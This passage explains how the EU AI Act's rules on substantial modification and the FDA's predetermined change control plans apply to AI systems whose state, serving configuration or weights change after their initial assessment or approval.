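Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk rules, after a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the exception for learning systems. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, had it assessed, and documented it, and if it stays within the limits of the original risk assessment.

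Ordinary updates to a recurrent state would probably not require a new assessment, because they are part of how the assessed system works. But a provider that tested only short conversations would find it harder to argue that the original assessment covered states reached after 100,000 tokens.

Changes to the serving configuration are easier to fit into the rule on substantial modification. Under Recital 128, a change of operating system or software architecture may affect compliance. If a provider switched to a lower-precision state and accuracy dropped by 15 points, that could be a substantial modification even though the weights were the same. CERRE notes that providers still need guidance on how to distinguish routine updates from substantial ones, which the Commission was preparing in June 2026.

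These articles also don't cover most ordinary chatbots, which aren't high-risk systems. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline to compare a later change against.

### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device get approval for future changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends that such a plan contain three documents:

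- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The guidance isn't binding, but a 2022 law gives the plans legal force. A manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each change made under an authorized plan, but generally needs one for a significant change outside it. The guidance explicitly includes models updated automatically by software, which it calls continuous learning. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a plan should also cover how often updates happen and whether they apply to all devices or differ between them.

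The protocol resembles the repeated test set described above because the manufacturer decides in advance what each new version must achieve. The FDA also wants the test data kept separate from the training data, to guard against a model passing only because it was trained on the test data.

If a device clears its state after each patient, that state is part of the device's normal operation, so the manufacturer would have to cover it in the original testing rather than in a change control plan. If each device instead kept what it learned from its own hospital's patients, the weights would differ between devices, and the manufacturer would need a plan that limits those differences and tests them against the acceptance criteria.
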